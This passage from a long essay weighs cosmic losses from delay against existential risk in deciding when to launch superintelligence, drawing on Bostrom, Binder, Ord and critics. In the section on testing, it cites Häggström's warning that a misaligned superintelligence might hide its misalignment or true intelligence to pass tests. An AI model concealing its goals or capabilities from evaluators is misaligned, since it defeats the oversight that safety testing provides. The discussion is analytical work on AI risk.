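The most interesting proposal is an AI whose goals are limited to one planet. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter expected accidents to involve prototypes that had been limited this way, both for safety and to make them easier to understand. Another replied that energy is useful for almost any goal, so even an AI with local goals would look for more of it elsewhere. The first commenter answered that energy from other stars would arrive far too late to be useful at home.

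An AI could also have reasons other than energy to leave. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* discusses a 2026 proposal by Sergey Popov that rational AI would see little point in colonising the Galaxy for prestige or romance. It replies that a rational AI would have other motives, such as scientific observation and keeping copies of what it values in case of disaster. Even an AI that cared only about its own planet might want to watch for rivals.

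Such an AI would need very little energy to expand. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. A square kilometre of perfectly efficient solar collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would gather that much in about nine hours. Even a weak preference for having a backup could therefore be enough to make the AI launch probes, although a few backups might not lead to a visible expansion.

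Modest goals among AIs could explain the silence only if they were almost universal. If all of Garrett's 50 million civilisations had ended with an AI, and only one AI in a thousand sought as much matter and energy as it could get, 50,000 would have set out to fill the Galaxy. A shared cause could make modest goals that common, for example if every civilisation used a training method that produced machines with limited goals. But the method would have to prevent exceptions even when the designers made mistakes, and such mistakes are the reason for fearing these machines.

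### AI as a weapon in a final war

Garrett's first scenario is more plausible as a filter because it doesn't require an AI that can survive without its makers. The AI only has to make a war faster or deadlier while depending on its makers for power, repairs and new chips. If the makers die, the AI stops working too, and neither spreads into space.

The catastrophe would have to happen after AI can help to destroy a civilisation but before machines can maintain themselves and expand without one. Once they can, a war on the home planet might kill every living thing there and still leave machines that could spread.

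A final war fought with AI could be a late filter, but it faces most of the objections to nuclear war as the filter. Almost every civilisation would have to die in this period without leaving enough survivors to try again many times. Some would presumably be politically united, or would develop self-sufficient machines before they built many weapons. AI is a reason to expect such wars to be more common and to leave fewer survivors, but nothing we know suggests that only one civilisation in millions would escape.

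## How much the universe loses while we wait

A civilisation that survived its own technology could spread through billions of galaxies. Until one does, the light of their stars supports nobody. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates how much is lost with each second of delay, and argues that this loss is a reason for care rather than speed. The loss can seem a reason to hurry towards a singularity, because superintelligent machines could probably start the expansion sooner than people could. The paper's main argument takes the impersonal view, on which possible future lives count as much as present ones.

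### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, and estimates that it has 10^13 stars. If an average star could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. With lifetimes of a century, each century of delay means 10^23 fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay means about 30 trillion fewer lives.

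The loss is far larger if minds can run on computers. Bostrom cites an estimate that machinery built around one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and takes 10^17 per second as enough for a human brain:

10^13 stars × 10^42 operations ÷ 10^17 operations per mind = 10^38 minds at once

A loss of 10^38 lives per century is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29. Milan Ćirković had earlier estimated the loss at 10^46 lives per century, assuming that colonists could use all the universe's growing disorder. Bostrom doesn't use that figure because no known technology comes close to doing this.

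Bostrom considers but rejects an argument for speeding up technology. The argument is that if bringing colonisation forward by one second creates ten trillion lives, faster technology seems to do more good than almost anything else a person could work on.

### Why safety outweighs speed

A delay loses some of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that the resources stay usable for T years and produce value at a steady rate, and that we have a probability P of surviving to use them. If we wait D years and thereby raise that probability by Δ, we gain on average as long as

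(P + Δ) × (T − D) > P × T, or D < T × Δ/(P + Δ)

Bostrom says only that galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and Δ is one percentage point, the longest worthwhile delay is at least 10 million years, because our chance of surviving after the delay, P + Δ, cannot exceed one. This matches his claim that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. If our chance of surviving were only 50 per cent, the same reduction would be worth a delay of almost 20 million years, because we lose nothing by delaying in the cases where we die anyway.

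The formula no longer includes the number of lives lost per second of delay. If that number is 10^29 rather than 10^13, the loss from extinction is larger in the same proportion, so a reader who finds simulated minds absurd can still accept the result. The size of the number matters only when we compare the cosmic future with other goals, such as ending poverty.

People can realistically change the date of colonisation by years or decades, which is negligible compared with 10 million years. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's first, second, third and fourth priority, but he does not show that waiting reduces the risk. Δ has to be the net change, because people who spend a decade making AI safer are also exposed to nuclear war and engineered diseases during that decade, and could end up no better off.

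### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Cosmology gives a better measure of the loss than Bostrom's estimate, which treats the future as a fixed amount of time that runs out at a constant rate. The expansion of space is accelerating, so even light sent today could never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it.

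The radius of this region shrinks by about one light-year per year, on a scale that expands with space. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the region loses 3 ÷ 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies a year. We would lose 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies if we waited a million years, and 2 per cent if we waited 100 million. These proportions are nearly the same for any ship that travels at more than 2 per cent of light speed.

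Three galaxies move out of our reach each year. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) still warns against a "grand strategy of haste", because the share of galaxies we lose matters more than the number.

If the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies we can reach, we can use Ord's loss in place of Bostrom's steady decline. It takes about 50 million years to lose one per cent, so a percentage point of survival is worth about five times as long a delay as before:

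| Chance of survival rises from | Loss worth accepting | Delay if the future lasts a billion years | Delay with Ord's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 100% | 1% | 10 million years | 50 million years |
| 50% to 51% | 2% | 20 million years | 100 million years |
| 10% to 11% | 9% | 90 million years | 500 million years |

If we waited a century, the universe would lose one part in 50 million. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised our chance of survival by more than that.

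This calculation leaves out the starlight wasted while we wait. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, as Ord points out, while matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could harness black holes would therefore lose little from the wasted starlight. One that could use only starlight would lose more by waiting, so Bostrom's shorter figure would be safer to use.

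Ord also assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If dark energy changed and the acceleration stopped, no galaxy would be permanently out of reach. If its density grew, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving less time than his figures suggest. Measurements fit a constant density but don't exclude either alternative.

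### Six hours to launch

The amount of matter we could reach depends far more on the speed of our ships than on when we launch them. At a tenth of light speed, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, designed a project to send self-replicating probes from the solar system to every galaxy within range. The probes fly directly to their targets, without stopping to refuel and copy themselves on the way. Fixed launchers provide the initial speed, and the rockets on board are needed only for braking. Better rockets allow faster flights:

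| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Braking rocket | Galaxies in range | Launch time, 30-gram payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 900 years |
| 0.8 | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 0.99 | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |

The payload is the part that builds copies of itself on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams by comparison with living things, since an acorn weighing about a gram can build an oak. The 500-tonne figure comes from a cautious 1980 engineering design. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies.

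The launch times assume that the project uses all the power from a Dyson sphere that converts a third of the Sun's light. Machines would build the sphere's collectors out of Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels and using the energy from each batch to mine material for the next. In the model, dismantling Mercury this way takes 31 years.

Even if the launch took 11,400 years, the longest time in the table, we would lose only about two millionths of the reachable galaxies. Raising the speed from 50% to 80% of light speed would bring more than six times as many galaxies into range. That gain would justify waiting over a billion years for better rockets, if there were no other way to get them.

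Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest parts of the design. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assumed, probes would have trouble getting beyond the Local Group, the roughly 55 galaxies that gravity binds to ours. In that case, we would lose no galaxies by waiting, because the expansion of space will never separate the Local Group.

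### The deadlines in order

| Time from now | Deadline |
|---|---|
| About 1 billion years | The Earth becomes too hot for complex life, and about 20% of the reachable galaxies have gone |
| 10 billion years | About 80% of the reachable galaxies have gone |
| 150 billion years | The last galaxies outside the Local Group slip out of reach |
| 1 to 100 trillion years | Stars stop forming |

Humanity would have to leave the Earth or find a way to cool it before it becomes uninhabitable. A civilisation that had moved elsewhere in the Galaxy by then could still reach most of the galaxies we can reach today.

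The loss of galaxies is slow at first and continues until only the Local Group is left. That point comes sooner for slower ships. At 2 per cent of light speed, nobody could leave the Local Group after about 80 billion years.

A civilisation expanding at light speed would reach half of the galaxies accessible to it within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion. Many of today's stars would have burnt out by then, but the smallest red dwarfs would still be shining. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (2000) argue that no civilisation could last for ever in a universe with constant dark energy, however well it managed its resources. They add that the death of the stars and the possible decay of matter are more pressing problems.

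### Would a patient civilisation sleep?

A civilisation might also gain something by waiting. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) propose in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that advanced civilisations have already expanded and are now lying dormant until the universe gets colder. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and offer it as an explanation for why we see no sign of other civilisations.

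Their argument rests on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The minimum is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. Any long computation must erase some bits, if only to correct errors. An amount of energy E therefore pays for at most

E ÷ (kT ln 2) erasures

The coldest place to dump waste heat is normally the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This radiation cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature will settle at around 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero, and the same energy will allow about 10^30 times as many bit erasures as it does now. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

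The full gain may be unattainable. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that below about 10^-8 kelvin, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. The cosmic background will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years, so a civilisation might reasonably wake up then, with a gain of around 300 million times. Its computers would also have to run slowly, because cold machines take a long time to shed heat.

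Sleepers would still need to expand first, before the galaxies drifted apart. Sandberg and colleagues think this expansion could be short and hard to notice. The sleepers could leave the stars burning, because starlight uses up little of a star's mass and building collectors to save the light would reveal them.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, find a mistake in the physics. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer, but the disorder doesn't have to go into the background radiation, because today's universe is full of matter that can absorb more disorder. A computer with access to a hot object and a cold one can run on the heat that flows between them and push its disorder into the cold one. This works until the two objects reach the same temperature. The number of bits the computer can erase doesn't depend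 on how cold the rest of the universe is, so a civilisation would lose nothing by computing now.

Waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. Until then, the cooling background is another reason to seize matter, even matter with no useful energy of its own. A civilisation could build containers from it, trap cold radiation inside, and use the radiation as another place to put disorder. Bennett and colleagues admit that their model is crude, and that a realistic treatment of the thinning radiation might undermine both sides' arguments.

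The rebuttal is convincing about the silence. If civilisations have no reason to wait before using their resources, a universe full of them should show visible activity. But the rebuttal has little effect on the case for patience, because even under the original hypothesis a civilisation had to gather its matter before going dormant, and the yearly loss of galaxies is the same whenever the computing happens.

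### If later lives count for less

The calculation so far counts a life in ten billion years as much as a life today. Bostrom says some discounting of the future would not change his conclusion, but this is true only if the discount rate is extremely low. If we value everything 1 per cent less for each year it lies in the future, postponing the whole future by one year reduces its value by 1 per cent. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is then worth a delay of about one year, not 50 million. At a discount rate of one part in a million per year, it is worth a delay of about 10,000 years.

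Discounting also makes distant galaxies almost worthless. The Virgo cluster is about 50 million light-years away, so at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, whatever colonists achieved there would count for about e^-500,000 of its full value. Somebody who discounts at that rate has no reason to worry about wasted galaxies and should choose between speed and safety by looking at the next few centuries.

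Utilitarians usually reject such discounting. Sandberg and colleagues similarly note that economists have reason to discount the prices of goods, but not wellbeing itself. We might also discount the future because we could die before it arrives. That is a good reason, but P already includes this risk, so discounting for it would count it twice.

### If more lives don't add up

Bostrom's argument also depends on value growing with the number of lives, though not necessarily in proportion. Someone might think that a second galaxy full of happy people adds less than the first. Suppose the first galaxy is worth one unit, and each tenfold increase in the number of galaxies adds one more. All 20 billion galaxies are then worth about 11.3 units. Losing a fifth of them lowers the total by only 0.1 units, which is less than 1 per cent, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would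 justify a delay of more than a billion years.

Doubts of this kind therefore strengthen the case for patience. They reduce the value of the last galaxies, which we lose by waiting, much more than they reduce the value of having any future at all.

The cosmic argument fails altogether if merely possible people don't count. An empty galaxy is then no loss, and speed matters mainly to people alive now, who may die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom also assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He thinks a civilisation able to colonise a supercluster could easily ensure this, but it might not do so.

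### If somebody else gets there first

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even a civilisation with no use for distant galaxies has a reason to claim them, because rivals might otherwise take them and use their resources against it. Since every civilisation can reason this way, and launching takes so few resources, none has a good reason to hold back.

Rivals do make delay more expensive. If they approach from all sides at our own speed, and we would meet them after t years, each year we wait moves the meeting line half a year's travel closer to home. The share of our territory that we lose by waiting D years is about

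3D ÷ 2t

The loud-aliens model predicts that we will meet aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. On those dates, and ignoring the expansion of space, we would lose 1 per cent of our territory by waiting 1.3 to 13 million years. Even with the earliest date, a century's delay would lose us less than one part in a million of that territory.

An early start is also worth little if the ships are slow. If one fleet left at half the speed of light and another followed a million years later at 0.8 of light speed, the second would overtake the first within 1.4 million light-years, long before either reached the Virgo cluster.

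From the impersonal view, losing a galaxy to rivals is not a loss if they fill it with lives as good as the ones we would have created. It is a loss only if they would use the galaxy badly or leave it empty.

We might not learn that we had rivals until they arrived. Ord describes how an expanding civilisation could hide by postponing all visible work in each galaxy until the light from that work could no longer warn anyone in its path. Waiting would waste some starlight, but a patient civilisation might consider that a small loss in exchange for surprise.

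## When to attempt the transition: background risk against transition risk

If we would lose so little of the universe by waiting a century, the better reason to hurry is that we might not survive that long. War, engineered diseases and other dangers threaten us every year. A superintelligence that served us well could protect us from them, but building it might destroy us.

The background risk is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe while no superintelligence exists. The transition risk is the one-off chance that creating superintelligence causes such a catastrophe. Waiting exposes us to more background risk but gives us time to reduce the transition risk. Other technologies pose the same problem. For example, a geoengineering project might remove most of the danger from climate change, or it might cause another disaster if engineers made serious mistakes.

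### The best moment to launch

In 2021, Binder published a model of this choice, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes as minimalist. Let λ be the background risk per year and p(t) the transition risk if we launch a superintelligence at time t. S(t) is the chance that we survive until then without one. A successful launch lets humanity achieve its full potential, and a failed one kills everybody. Our overall chance of success is then

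S(t) × (1 − p(t))

Another year of waiting shrinks S by the fraction λ. It also raises 1 − p by the fraction −p′/(1 − p), where p′ is the yearly change in p and is negative while the risk is falling. So waiting improves our chance as long as

−p′/(1 − p) > λ

Because 1 − p is never more than one, we should wait if another year of research would cut the transition risk by more percentage points than the background risk adds.

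Now suppose that research reduces the transition risk at a constant proportional rate γ, so that −p′ = γp. Waiting then pays while γp > λ(1 − p), and the best moment to launch is when p has fallen to

λ/(λ + γ)

If p starts at 20 per cent, an immediate launch has an 80 per cent chance of success. The formula gives these results for waiting until the best moment:

| Background risk per year (λ) | Rate at which transition risk falls (γ) | Launch when risk reaches | Wait | Overall chance of success |
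|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 79 years | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | None | 80% |

The first two rows differ only in the background risk. Someone who waited 30 years in a world with a background risk of 1 per cent would have a 73 per cent chance of success, which is worse than launching at once. Smaller timing errors matter much less; in the first row, launching ten years too early or too late lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

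If the background risk never falls below some minimum, humanity eventually dies out unless it launches, so even a very dangerous launch is better than waiting for ever. The model also limits how long it is worth waiting. Our chance after waiting can't exceed S, so once S falls below 80 per cent, we are worse off than if we had launched at the start with an 80 per cent chance. S falls to that level after 223 years at a background risk of 0.1 per cent and after 22 years at 1 per cent. If we could bring the background risk towards zero without a superintelligence, these limits would disappear and we would never have to accept a large gamble.

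The condition for waiting compares only the present moment with the next one. If safety research stalls for a decade and then advances quickly, waiting could be right even though nothing improves this year. The model also treats all successes as equally good and leaves out outcomes worse than extinction. Including the yearly loss of reachable galaxies would make no noticeable difference.

### Estimating the background risk

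A related model from the charity evaluator GiveWell starts from a survey at a Future of Humanity Institute conference, where the median participant gave a 19 per cent probability to human extinction by 2100. Five of those percentage points came from advanced AI, which leaves 14 for everything else. Spread over the model's 85 years, this is a background risk of a little under 0.2 per cent a year. With γ at 10 per cent, the best time to launch under Binder's formula would be when the transition risk is slightly under 2 per cent.

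GiveWell asks how much an earlier arrival of AI would have to increase AI risk to cancel the benefit of fewer years exposed to other dangers. On the survey's figures, and with the other risk spread evenly over the years, arriving one year sooner avoids about 0.16 percentage points of other risk. An increase in AI risk from 5 to 5.16 per cent, a relative rise of about 3 per cent, would cancel that benefit.

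People who attend conferences on human extinction may worry about it more than others do, and their estimates were guesses. The value of γ is even less certain, since nobody has measured how fast research reduces the transition risk. Binder thought any such estimate very speculative, but was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### Why frightened actors launch too early

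So far λ has been the risk to humanity as a whole, but a government usually cares more about the survival of its own country, which is less secure. If humanity's background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and a state threatened by nuclear war faces a 1 per cent chance of destruction each year, that state would launch at a transition risk of 9 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

If the starting risk were 20 per cent, the government would launch a superintelligence after 8 years, even if it were neither reckless nor mistaken about the risk. Humanity's chance of success would then be about 90 per cent, compared with 96 per cent if everyone had waited the full 30 years. If several actors could build a superintelligence, the one that felt most threatened would launch first, however patient the others were.

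Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk. For example, a technique might cut the transition risk from 12 per cent to 8 per cent, prompting a threatened government that had been waiting to attempt the transition immediately. Humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 per cent.

However, the technique does this harm only if, without it, something would have stopped the government before it launched, such as a treaty or the end of the threat it faced. Otherwise, the government would have launched without the technique about three years later, at a risk of 9 per cent, so the technique would have helped slightly.

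### Speed for the sake of people alive now

Ordinary death becomes a reason for haste on the person-affecting view, which counts only how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom considered this view at the end of his 2003 paper on cosmic delay. He argued that if nobody alive would benefit from colonising space, extinction would shorten some six billion lives by an average of about 40 years. That would be a terrible disaster, but comparable to other tragedies such as poverty, hunger and disease.

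But a singularity or a cure for ageing might come within our lifetimes. Because people forecast technology so badly, he thought it unreasonable to put the chance below 1 per cent. Some people now alive might then live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. Even a small chance of this could be worth a great deal, unless extra years and abilities soon add little to a life, as extra money adds little for the rich.

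On the person-affecting view, it isn't enough for humanity to survive and spread through space if everyone alive today dies first. So although safety automatically comes first on the impersonal view, on this one we have to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills them all.

### Where 97 per cent comes from

To quantify this comparison, Bostrom (2026) assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A superintelligence that worked well could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

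If launching a superintelligence now has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The threshold depends on how much a superintelligence would lengthen and improve life. If it added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent.

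Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who refuses to play is safe. But the threshold applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. It leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower, just as a patient may be able to wait for a better surgeon.

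### How long to wait

To find the best delay, Bostrom uses a formula much like Binder's, with ordinary mortality in place of the background risk. With 40 years left on average, the yearly death rate m₀ is 2.5 per cent, or 25 times the lower background risk used above. After a successful launch it falls to m₁, about 0.07 per cent. If research reduces the transition risk at a continuous rate r, life expectancy is highest when we launch at a risk of

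(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The small term m₁ appears because the years before a launch also have value, so dying in a launch means losing more than the prize.

If people also discount the future at 3 per cent a year, we replace m₀ + r in the formula with m₀ + r + 0.03. These are the resulting delays, with the delay under 3 per cent discounting in brackets:

| Transition risk falls each year by | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
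|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (none) | None (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 5% | None (none) | 9 years (15 years) | 18 years (24 years) |
| 10% | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9 years (11 years) | 14 years (16 years) |
| 50% | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

The yearly reductions are proportional, so a 10 per cent reduction would lower a risk of 50 per cent to 45 per cent after a year. Delays are longest when progress is fairly slow, because very fast research soon makes the launch safe enough, while with very slow research, waiting achieves too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

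A large risk can remain even when the best delay is several years. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is after 9 years, when the launch would still have a 32 per cent chance of killing everybody alive. Average life expectancy at the start would be about 774 years despite that risk.

Discounting makes people more patient because the centuries they hope to gain count for less, while the next few decades keep most of their value. If life after a launch is much better than life now, discounting has the opposite effect, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. A better life also shortens the wait. With 3 per cent discounting, doubling its quality cuts the 15-year delay in the table to about 6 years. But however good life became, waiting would still be worthwhile if the launch risk were above 52 per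 cent, because we have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Many people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. Bostrom allows for this by counting each additional year as worth somewhat less than the one before. Moderate caution of this kind lengthens the delay from 6 years to about 9.

### The old and the young

People with different life expectancies have conflicting interests in when to launch, which the average of 40 years of remaining life obscures. In Bostrom's formula without discounting, if the transition risk falls by 5 per cent a year, people with five years left do best to launch at any risk below 79 per cent, while those with 60 years left do best to wait until it has fallen to 23 per cent. People whose lives are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

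Bostrom argues that moral views which give extra weight to the worst off favour an earlier launch, because the sick and the old are among the worst off and can't wait. He rejects the objection that people who have already lived seventy years have had their share, so the young should come first. One of his reasons is that a successful launch would restore health and youth, which would make further decades far more valuable than they are in old age today.

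The background death rate could also change. If we became confident that medicine would reduce age-related deaths by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years would carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Cures for ageing would therefore be a reason to wait longer before attempting superintelligence. But systems just short of superintelligence could make wars or engineered diseases more likely, which would shorten the best delay.

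### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The table assumes that the risk falls at a constant rate, but Bostrom expects progress to be uneven. Until a superintelligence exists, or is nearly ready, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it, adjust it and use it to help with the research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that as the easier problems run out.

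Suppose the transition risk is 30 per cent when the system is ready. If research could reduce it by only 5 per cent a year, then under the formula without discounting we should launch at once. But if researchers could halve the risk in the first four months, a pause of that length would clearly be worthwhile, since only about 0.8 per cent of people would die in the meantime. Once the risk had fallen to 15 per cent and progress had returned to 5 per cent a year, we should launch.

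Bostrom therefore finds that the best pause at this stage is often a few months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, it is also better to reach this stage sooner, and he sums up the two findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". As many people die during a year of early research as during a year spent on the finished system, but the year of early research does less to make the launch safer.

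This advice depends heavily on the burst of progress. If the most important problems have to be solved before the system is built, a fast approach shortens the period when work is most useful. Studying the finished system could also be dangerous. Bostrom tries a version in which the death rate doubles at this stage, but he assumes the system can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so it can't escape while researchers are testing it.

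He also models the tests, assuming that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is and that a test fails with a probability equal to the current risk. Researchers test again each time they have reduced the risk by another 20 per cent. They should launch soon if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing, so the best plan is to let the test results determine the launch date instead of fixing it in advance.

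These tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at separating moderate risks. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent, so one pass barely changes the odds between them. The model also assumes that the system doesn't try to influence the result. Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might hide its misalignment or even how intelligent it is. A system that could do this might pass every test and still be extremely dangerous.

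### The critics

Bostrom deliberately leaves out the impersonal view and what he calls arcane considerations, including aliens, the simulation hypothesis and reasoning from our own existence. His calculations therefore ignore any evidence from the silent sky about the dangers ahead. They also assign no value to the future generations he put first in earlier work.

Häggström, who with Verendel had examined Hanson's argument about the filter, finds this combination irresponsible. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. Here the bold claim is that we should move quickly, and the modest one is that speed would be best if only existing people counted. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first.

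The paper does say its models don't support any particular policy. When readers made a similar complaint online, Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He said it might be one part of a more plausible view, and he thought it worth working out what each part implies. This is a fair defence of the calculations, but a weaker one of the slogan and the surgery comparison, which readers can easily repeat without the assumption behind them.

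Häggström also objects that the paper counts people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand years of life. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families, but argues that it roughly cancels out because the young also care about their parents. His argument doesn't cover people who are not yet born.

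Even a modest concern for later generations would justify a much longer wait. One online critic suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of the future. In the case above where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, they could then wait about 22 years instead of 9, which would cut the risk at launch from 32 per cent to 16 per cent. So the person-affecting view supports Bostrom's short delays only if people care very little about what happens after they die.

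The calculation also gives the same average life expectancy for two very different disasters. In the first, there is a 32 per cent chance that everybody dies. In the second, 32 per cent of people are certain to die and the rest live for centuries. A critic argued that most people would find the second bargain horrifying, and that the first should seem worse to anyone who cares about the future, since it might leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. He also emphasised that the 97 per cent threshold shows only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable.

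Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on immortality. This objection is serious only when the promised lives are very long. With 40 years to lose and 1,400 to gain, a gamble raises life expectancy only if its chance of success is more than 3 per cent, and no earlier generation had a chance that good. But if the prize were a million years, a chance of 1 in 25,000 would be enough.

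Several readers thought Bostrom paid too little attention to other ways of saving people alive today, such as research on ageing or preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later. He agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but noted that anti-ageing research has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses to be preserved. His reply leaves open how much faster the research might go if societies treated it as a serious alternative to an early launch.

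Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everybody to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. When another reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. Bostrom may be right about the purpose of the analysis, but this decision affects billions of patients with different interests, and whoever launches would decide for all of them.

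### Slowing down by a year or two

A developer that considers slowing down by a year or two faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale. If the transition risk is now 20 per cent, a pause is better than an immediate launch when it reduces that risk by more than these amounts:

| What we risk by waiting | One-year pause | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk of 0.1% a year | 0.08 percentage points | 0.16 percentage points |
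| Background risk of 1% a year | 0.8 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
| Ordinary mortality, with 40 years left on average | 2 percentage points | 4 percentage points |

For humanity as a whole, a short pause is worthwhile even if it reduces the transition risk very slightly. On the person-affecting view, it has to reduce the risk much more, but a cut from 20 to 16 per cent in two years would be enough.

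The reduction in risk has to take into account what everyone else does during the pause. Suppose a careful developer could use two years to cut the risk of its own launch from 20 to 15 per cent. If there is a one in five chance that a careless rival launches first in that time, at a risk of 40 per cent, the average risk is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40, or 20 per cent, and the pause has gained nothing.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to spend its lead on extra precautions. This approach needs no new enforcement authority, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leaders are only a few months ahead, so one developer could hardly pause for two years alone. A longer pause would need competitors or governments to cooperate. He suggests, for example, that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period,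 with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres were idle.

Such agreements could fail in several ways. Some parties might continue in secret, or governments might exempt their military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, especially if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

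An early pause could use up people's willingness to pause later, when the system is nearly finished and Bostrom expects a month of research on it to reduce the risk much more than a month of earlier research would. But a late pause requires people to recognise when the system is that close to completion, and to stop while their competitors are close behind.

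## Whether a filter ahead of us favours haste or patience

The case for waiting depends on how dangerous the coming years would be without a superintelligence. GiveWell's survey figures imply a background risk of a little under 0.2 per cent a year. If the Great Filter is late, civilisations like ours face a far greater risk. Whether that is a reason to hurry depends on whether the danger is present every year, comes from the creation of superintelligence itself, or arrives with each new technology.

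If one civilisation in a thousand got from our stage to a lasting expansion, the filter ahead of us would be mild, accounting for only three of the twenty-two powers of ten in Hanson's limit.

### A danger that returns every year

If the filter is a background risk that only one civilisation in a thousand survives for 200 years, the yearly risk λ follows from

e^(−200λ) = 1/1,000, so λ = 6.9/200 ≈ 3.5%

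Under Binder's timing rule, we should launch a superintelligence once the transition risk has fallen to λ/(λ + γ), where λ is the background risk and γ is the rate at which research reduces the transition risk. If γ is 10 per cent, increasing λ from 0.1 to 3.5 per cent raises the acceptable transition risk from about 1 to about 26 per cent.

If the transition risk were 20 per cent today, we should therefore launch at once, with an 80 per cent chance of success. Someone who didn't know about the filter and waited 30 years for a safer launch would have only a 35 per cent chance.

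But an average over 200 years doesn't tell us when the danger begins. If it comes from a weapon that nobody will be able to build for another 50 years, we lose almost nothing by waiting until shortly before then. Fifty years of research at the same rate would cut the transition risk from 20 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. With a filter of this kind, we need to hurry only if the weapon is close to being built.

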